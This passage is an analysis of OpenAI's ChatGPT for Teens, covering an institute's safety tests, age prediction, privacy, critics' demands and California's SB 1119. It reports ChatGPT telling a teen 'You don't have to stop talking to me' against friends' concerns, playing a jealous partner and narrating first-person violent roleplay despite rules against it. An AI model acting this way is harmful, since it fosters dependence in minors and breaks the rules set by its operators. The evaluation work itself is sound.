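The rules against acting like a friend had much less effect. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Lauren Jonas told NPR that the model should not "be the friend of a teen". The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies after the launch were practically the same as before, and a few matched almost word for word.

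When asked its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered "Probably deep blue" and added a blue heart. When a tester mentioned friends who thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It turned down a tester who confessed to having a crush on it, then offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way".

The institute also objected to phrases like "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply feelings. They may break OpenAI's rule, read strictly, but they are ordinary politeness, and a teen in distress might find a reply without them cold. Telling a teen that there is no need to cut back on ChatGPT is much worse, because it contradicts friends who may be right.

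ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the teen described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was the teen's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI could fix this without making ChatGPT less warm, because ChatGPT already makes this suggestion for other risks.

ChatGPT's limits on roleplay also had gaps. It rejected obvious declarations of love, but when testers spoke to it as a jealous partner would, it sometimes played along. In another test, it said it would keep a scene about a shooting at a carnival non-graphic, then narrated it in the first person as the father in the scene. OpenAI's rules forbid first-person violent roleplay with teens even when it isn't graphic.

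### Time limits

The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Each came in a single conversation of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than how long the teen has been using ChatGPT.

This makes OpenAI's own figure on how often teens stop after a reminder less reassuring, because the figure leaves out many long sessions if reminders are this rare.

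Quiet Hours worked better, since ChatGPT shut down completely for the scheduled period, but the testers found that a teen could get around them without the parent's help. OpenAI may have a good argument for leaving Study Hours flexible, but that argument doesn't apply to Quiet Hours, which are supposed to make ChatGPT unavailable.

### Teens with adult accounts

The institute also tested whether age prediction would identify teens who had signed up as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents' permission, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen settings.

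Fowler (2026) argued in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. Fowler works with the institute, so the article doesn't independently confirm the results.

OpenAI told Fried that age prediction is designed to wait for several signals and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute saw no change in the safeguards on its accounts.

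The test therefore stopped halfway through the period OpenAI says it needs, so it can't show that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version permanently. The testers may also have made their accounts harder to identify by using them both after school and during school hours, when a real 13-year-old would normally be in class.

But it makes sense to treat a statement like "I'm 13" differently from a vague clue such as an interest in ninth-grade biology. Some adults might say it as a joke or while writing a story, so it shouldn't permanently classify a user as a teenager. OpenAI could still apply the teen settings at once and ask the user to verify their age. In two weeks, a 13-year-old could have many conversations that OpenAI considers unsuitable for teens.

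The institute also found no meaningful difference between replies to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and replies to those registered to 17-year-olds. A single set of rules for everyone under 18 is easier to build, but a reply written for a 17-year-old may be too difficult or too mature for a 13-year-old.

### Privacy settings

The institute found that teens and adults had the same privacy protections, with few exceptions. Its affiliate, Common Sense Privacy, reviewed more than 31 OpenAI policies and found unclear or missing commitments on over a third of its criteria. Memory, personalised marketing and personalised ads were on by default on the new teen accounts.

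The testers saw no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which is what OpenAI promises. They often saw product recommendations with photos, prices and links to shops. These may not count as advertising if nobody paid for them, but a 13-year-old is unlikely to notice the difference. The promise not to show ads to teens appears in OpenAI's help articles but not in its legal documents. Personalised ads are also switched on in a teen's account, which is odd if OpenAI never means to show any.

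OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but it doesn't check this at sign-up. If a teen asks the company to delete their data, the request keeps the data out of future training but can't remove what a model has already learned.

### How reliable is the October assessment?

The comparison before and after the launch has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledged. It can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of any change OpenAI made to the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI released new models on 6 August, during the first round, and on 3 September, during the second. The fall in hotline referrals may therefore have little to do with ChatGPT for Teens. This doesn't change what a teen would have seen in September, but it makes it hard to attribute any of the changes to the launch.

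The institute didn't measure how often its raters agreed with one another. This matters little for whether a reply names a hotline, which is easy to check, but two careful people could easily disagree about whether "that sounds upsetting" makes ChatGPT sound like a friend.

All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results may not apply in countries with different hotlines or where OpenAI offers different features. The institute also did not test voice mode, image generation, group chats or the settings that make ChatGPT's tone warmer. Its findings on friend-like language might have been worse if it had tested those tone settings.

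Testers are not teenagers, and a real teen might never mention a problem, or might hint at it for weeks without being explicit, which would be harder for ChatGPT to recognise. The assessment shows how ChatGPT responds to certain messages, but not how often teens send them or how many teens are harmed.

The Youth AI Safety Institute receives money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, and says it has full editorial independence. ABC News reported that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media. That funding would be more likely to soften the verdict than to harden it, though other technology companies also contribute. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter protections, so it isn't neutral. The institute did let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors and published the company's objection about account linking along with its own results.

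The individual findings deserve more attention than the "Unacceptable Risk" rating. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a harm with severe consequences counts as unacceptable unless it is unlikely to happen, however well the product does elsewhere. That rule is reasonable when a missed warning could be fatal, but a chatbot that misses 12% of suicidal teens could get the same rating as one that misses 60%, and that difference would matter to parents.

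### Earlier ratings and tests

Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT have become harsher. In 2025, KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that the organisation considered ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teens, safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners. The organisation raised its rating to "High Risk" on 23 October 2025, after the first parental controls came out. In November it separately rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for mental health support.

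That doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous. The institute added tests for severe harms and long crisis conversations in 2026, and it warned against using the ratings to measure how the product had changed. The overall rating in October 2026 also combined two earlier assessments, one of which was already "Unacceptable".

The November 2025 test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but could not deal safely with the full range of mental health conditions. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) added that they missed warning signs and tended to offer physical explanations for mental health symptoms. All four failed, so moving a teen from ChatGPT to one of the others in late 2025 would not have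 solved the problem.

In 2025, researchers from another watchdog group tested ChatGPT by posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about the danger but then gave detailed, personalized plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, according to WCCB Charlotte. A year later, the institute found that ChatGPT generally refused such requests. ChatGPT appears to have improved, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from these results because the two groups used different prompts.

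The Family Online Safety Institute's earlier test of the parental controls, like the October assessment, found delays before protections took effect.

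## What do critics want instead, and how have OpenAI and lawmakers answered?

OpenAI's main critics want proof that ChatGPT's safeguards work before OpenAI offers it to teens, or at least enough information for outsiders to judge. They don't ask OpenAI to keep teenagers from AI until 18. OpenAI has instead kept access open and backed new rules. The most important of these is a California law signed in September 2026, which lets teens use chatbots but will require default time limits, risk assessments and outside audits.

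### What each group has asked for

| Who | What they asked for | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairplay | Don't target minors with ChatGPT until it is proven safe | 16 September 2025 | OpenAI's plans for a teen version and parental controls |
| Moonshot | Tell parents about serious concerns, as one measure of many | 16 July 2026 | The July post, which includes its endorsement |
| Common Sense Media | Offer a separate teen version, with evidence that it works | 18 August 2026 | The launch of ChatGPT for Teens |
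| Tech Justice Law | Explain how the safeguards work and allow outside tests | 18 August 2026 | The launch |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Stop marketing the product and keep teens off ChatGPT until it is safe | 7 October 2026 | Its own test results |

None of the critics in the table was responding to the July post, though their demands all bear on its argument.

Fairplay (2025) left it unclear whether OpenAI should bar teens or only stop designing and advertising for them. Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, was more specific a year later in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, published the week of the August launch. Golin said that parts of the announcement looked like progress, but that OpenAI was not bound to them. He wanted the most protective settings on by default, including a time limit that a parent could change.

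Golin also doubted OpenAI's plan to notify parents. Lauren Jonas had told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. Golin asked how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Those are reasonable questions, and OpenAI could answer them without revealing anything about individual teens.

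On launch day, Common Sense Media called distinct, age-appropriate products for minors "the right direction". Seven weeks later, its Youth AI Safety Institute wanted teens off ChatGPT until OpenAI could offer a safe version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work.

Tech Justice Law, which has represented families who blame AI companies for their children's deaths, asked for less. In *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026), the group's director, Meetali Jain, called for openness about how OpenAI builds its products and for independent testing. OpenAI could do both without any teen losing access. But the group may want more. In 2025 it supported a California bill that would have kept many chatbots from minors, according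 to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*.

Anthropic limits its own products to adults, but that rule is not a demand that OpenAI do the same. A teen may be able to get around the rule by entering a false birth date.

Support for OpenAI's safeguards is easier to find than support for teen access itself. Moonshot endorsed the notices to parents. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* mentions the company's work with the American Federation of Teachers, but that work doesn't mean the union believes every 13-year-old should have ChatGPT at home.

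Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favours the new notifications about eating disorders. One of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents, and under 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or part of the problem. Like the other experts Engadget interviewed, she saw the need to link accounts as a weakness.

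### Who has to prove what?

In 2025, California nearly put the burden of proof on AI companies. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have let a company offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and validating the user at the expense of facts or the child's safety. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to include the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

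A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that no general chatbot could meet this test. Advice on healthy eating is useful to most people, but it might encourage a girl's undisclosed eating disorder, and the company would still be liable. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, answered that the harms came from design choices, such as making a chatbot imitate intimacy. Both arguments have some force, because OpenAI can choose whether ChatGPT talks like a friend but can't know about every illness a user keeps secret.

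Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. He wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether." OpenAI made almost the same argument in its July 2026 post. Unlike OpenAI, Newsom doesn't sell a chatbot, but he gave no more evidence for the argument than the company did.

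Nobody can prove that ChatGPT will never give a teen a dangerous reply, because it writes a new reply each time. Testers can only estimate how often it gives one. If they send 3,000 messages from invented teens in crisis and see no dangerous reply, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate for such messages is below 1 in 1,000. A million such messages from real teens could still produce up to 1,000 dangerous replies.

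The institute's 95% standard for crisis disclosures is more practical, but a chatbot that barely met it would still miss 500 of every 10,000 teens who disclose a crisis. Someone therefore has to decide what failure rate is low enough to count as "proven safe".

"Safe" could also mean that teens do better with ChatGPT than without it. Golin suggested trying the notifications with a smaller group first, to see whether they improve outcomes for teens as well as flag the right chats. OpenAI's gradual rollout of ChatGPT for Teens was a good opportunity for such a test.

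In its June 2026 proposals, OpenAI accepted part of the responsibility, writing that companies should assess risks to young people and address them "before harm occurs". It also wants those assessments to count benefits such as learning, which is fair. OpenAI currently decides for itself whether it has done enough, and the remaining dispute is mostly about who should make that decision for companies.

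In *We're crash-testing AI*, the Youth AI Safety Institute compares its work to crash-testing cars. But a car with a poor crash rating can usually stay on sale, and buyers decide for themselves. Keeping teens off ChatGPT until it passes safety tests is closer to how governments treat new medicines, which need approval before they can be sold.

Requiring proof that no harm is foreseeable seems unreasonable, since hardly anything teenagers use could meet that standard. It is much more reasonable to expect OpenAI to prove that a safeguard works before advertising it to parents. OpenAI chose to make the promise, it has the data, and a parent who relies on a notification that never comes may watch their child less closely.

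### What would a ban cost, and where would teens go?

Teens would lose far less from a pause of a few months than from a ban until 18. The pause would most hurt those who use ChatGPT well and have no good substitute, such as a student who works through algebra in Study Mode because nobody at home can help. But the argument about preparing for adult life barely applies to a short pause, because a 14-year-old would still have years to practise.

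A more serious objection is that teens might move to services with weaker protections. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* argued in October 2025 that teens "inevitably find the weakest links" when companies' protections differ, and recommended shared minimum standards. The claim is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how many teens would switch.

Suppose another chatbot is twice as risky for teens as ChatGPT, and using no chatbot carries no risk. Closing ChatGPT to teens would then reduce total harm only if fewer than half of them switched to the other chatbot. If it were five times as risky, fewer than one in five could switch. ChatGPT's nearest rivals may not be much worse, since they failed the same mental health test in 2025, but some companion apps probably are.

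Other teens would stay on ChatGPT by claiming to be adults. A ban would give them a much stronger reason to lie, because giving their real age would lose them all access instead of just some features, as it does today. Those who lied would get the adult version if age prediction missed them, as it missed the institute's test accounts. A ban would need better age checks to work, and OpenAI could use the same checks to protect teens without a ban.

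ChatGPT already has an age limit of 13. According to the October assessment, the institute's testers opened accounts with various ages and were never asked to verify them. An unverified limit mainly keeps out children who give their real age or whose parents enforce it.

Australia has had a stricter limit for social media since 10 December 2025, when major platforms had to start taking reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. But the number of accounts closed doesn't show where the teens went. Australia is also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because teens would probably switch between chatbots more often. A teen who moves from Instagram to an obscure app won't find her friends there, while a chatbot works just as well for one person.

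### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

OpenAI and Common Sense Media each planned a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from some AI systems. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The alliance was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

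The joint measure called for age checks, parental controls, independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It would also have stopped chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, said working together was better than confusing voters with two competing measures.

EPIC (2026) also criticized the measure, saying that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let companies write the rules that govern them. Common Sense Media says it wrote the measure itself, which weakens the last objection, although it still needed terms OpenAI would support. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes this fast.

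By 12 February, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the ballot measure, according to a joint statement from Fairplay (2026) and the advocacy group Encode AI. In March, EPIC and other groups were still asking the company to withdraw it fully. The legislature then passed its own bill.

### What California's new law requires

Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and O'Leary had urged Newsom to sign it.

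Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The table compares some of them, as described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), with ChatGPT for Teens in autumn 2026.

| | SB 1119 | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| One session | One hour, unless a parent changes it | No fixed limit, but some break reminders |
| Whole day | Two hours, unless a parent changes it | No limit unless a parent or teen sets Quiet Hours |
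| Memory under 16 | Off, unless a parent turns it on | On by default in most places |
| Memory at 16 and 17 | On by default only with extra safety controls | On by default in most places |
| Advertising | Can relate to the current chat, but not use personal information from it | No ads on accounts identified as teens' |

The time limits are close to what Golin wanted. OpenAI argued against uniform defaults in May. In its letter supporting the bill, it praises tools that let parents limit use but doesn't mention the default limits. It also says further study could improve "key provisions", so OpenAI may still seek changes.

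Teens with no linked parent cannot change the default settings. A 17-year-old who wants a third hour for exam revision would have to link an account. This gives teens a new reason to link accounts, but also another reason to claim to be adults.

The law partly deals with that problem. Companies must either use an age bracket supplied by the device's operating system or app store, or give every user the child protections. If a mother set up her daughter's phone with the right age, the daughter could no longer avoid the protections just by telling ChatGPT she was 20. The system is built around downloading and opening apps, so it may help less when a teen uses ChatGPT in a browser.

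Lawmakers compromised on memory. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer for Fairplay, had called it "a major gap in safety" that ChatGPT for Teens did not restrict long-term memory by default, according to So. OpenAI had defended memory as a safety feature. The law turns off most memory for younger teens but exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

Companies must also refer teens in crisis to a suitable service, such as a hotline. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the teen a direct way to reach a crisis line. Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from flattering teens excessively, expressing romantic interest or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

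"Reasonable measures" is a much easier standard to meet than AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable". California requires a company to assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot and reduce those it finds, but the company doesn't have to prove the chatbot is safe first, get a regulator's approval or reach a particular test score.

An earlier draft of the bill included a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, as well as punitive damages, but lawmakers removed both, according to the bill's successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had sought to speak with Newsom shortly before the bill passed, and that a late amendment narrowed when families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week. It is unclear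 whether Altman influenced the amendment.

Families can still sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis support, default settings or harmful replies. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million.

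The first audit is not due until 1 January 2029, by which time someone who is 16 in December 2026 will be an adult. Companies will only have to publish a high-level summary, and the reports the attorney general obtains will stay confidential. This is better than relying on a company's word, but much less open than what Jain asked for.

SB 1119 covers chatbots available to users in California, so teens elsewhere depend on their own states' laws or on OpenAI applying the same rules everywhere. In October 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary still described an "absence of federal action."

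### OpenAI's proposal for an international institute

In June 2026, before the G7 summit in Évian, France, OpenAI called for an international institute on youth AI safety. It could be a new body or a national AI institute with a wider role. It would share research and advise governments and companies as the technology changes.

OpenAI set out nine principles alongside the proposal, including age estimation, parental controls, protection of minors' data and independent audits. OpenAI also wrote that responsibility "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves", which is close to what many of its critics say.

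A shared institute could spare countries from repeating the same tests, and common standards would reduce the risk of teens moving to the chatbot with the fewest protections. But OpenAI describes a body that collects evidence and gives advice, without the power to stop a company from offering an unsafe product. The institute would also depend on companies for data about how teens use chatbots. OpenAI wants governments to have enforcement powers, but it treats those as a matter for legislation.

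Common Sense Media's institute told OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT, four months after OpenAI named it as one of the initiatives to build on.

### Ties between OpenAI and the groups that judge it

OpenAI and Common Sense Media have worked together since January 2024, when they announced a partnership on AI guidelines and educational materials, according to Common Sense Media (2024). Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest.

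Common Sense Media says the institute's conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board. When the institute launched, Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation said that "independent evaluation and public accountability matter."

The October rating is good evidence that OpenAI's money did not buy a favourable verdict. Anthropic's funding could raise the suspicion that it bought an unfavourable one, since the two companies compete, but Anthropic doesn't accept teenage users and would gain little directly if they left ChatGPT. The launch announcement doesn't say how much each funder gave, which makes it hard to judge how much losing either one's money would matter.

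OpenAI's funding of a campaign group is more troubling. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a San Francisco Standard report that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promoted the joint measure, was "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The coalition had not mentioned OpenAI on its website or in its messages to child-safety groups, so some groups supported it without knowing who was paying. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

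OpenAI had publicly backed the measure, but a parents' group deciding whether to join a campaign would reasonably want to know that an AI company was paying for it. Support from groups that didn't know should count as weak evidence that child-safety advocates agreed with OpenAI.
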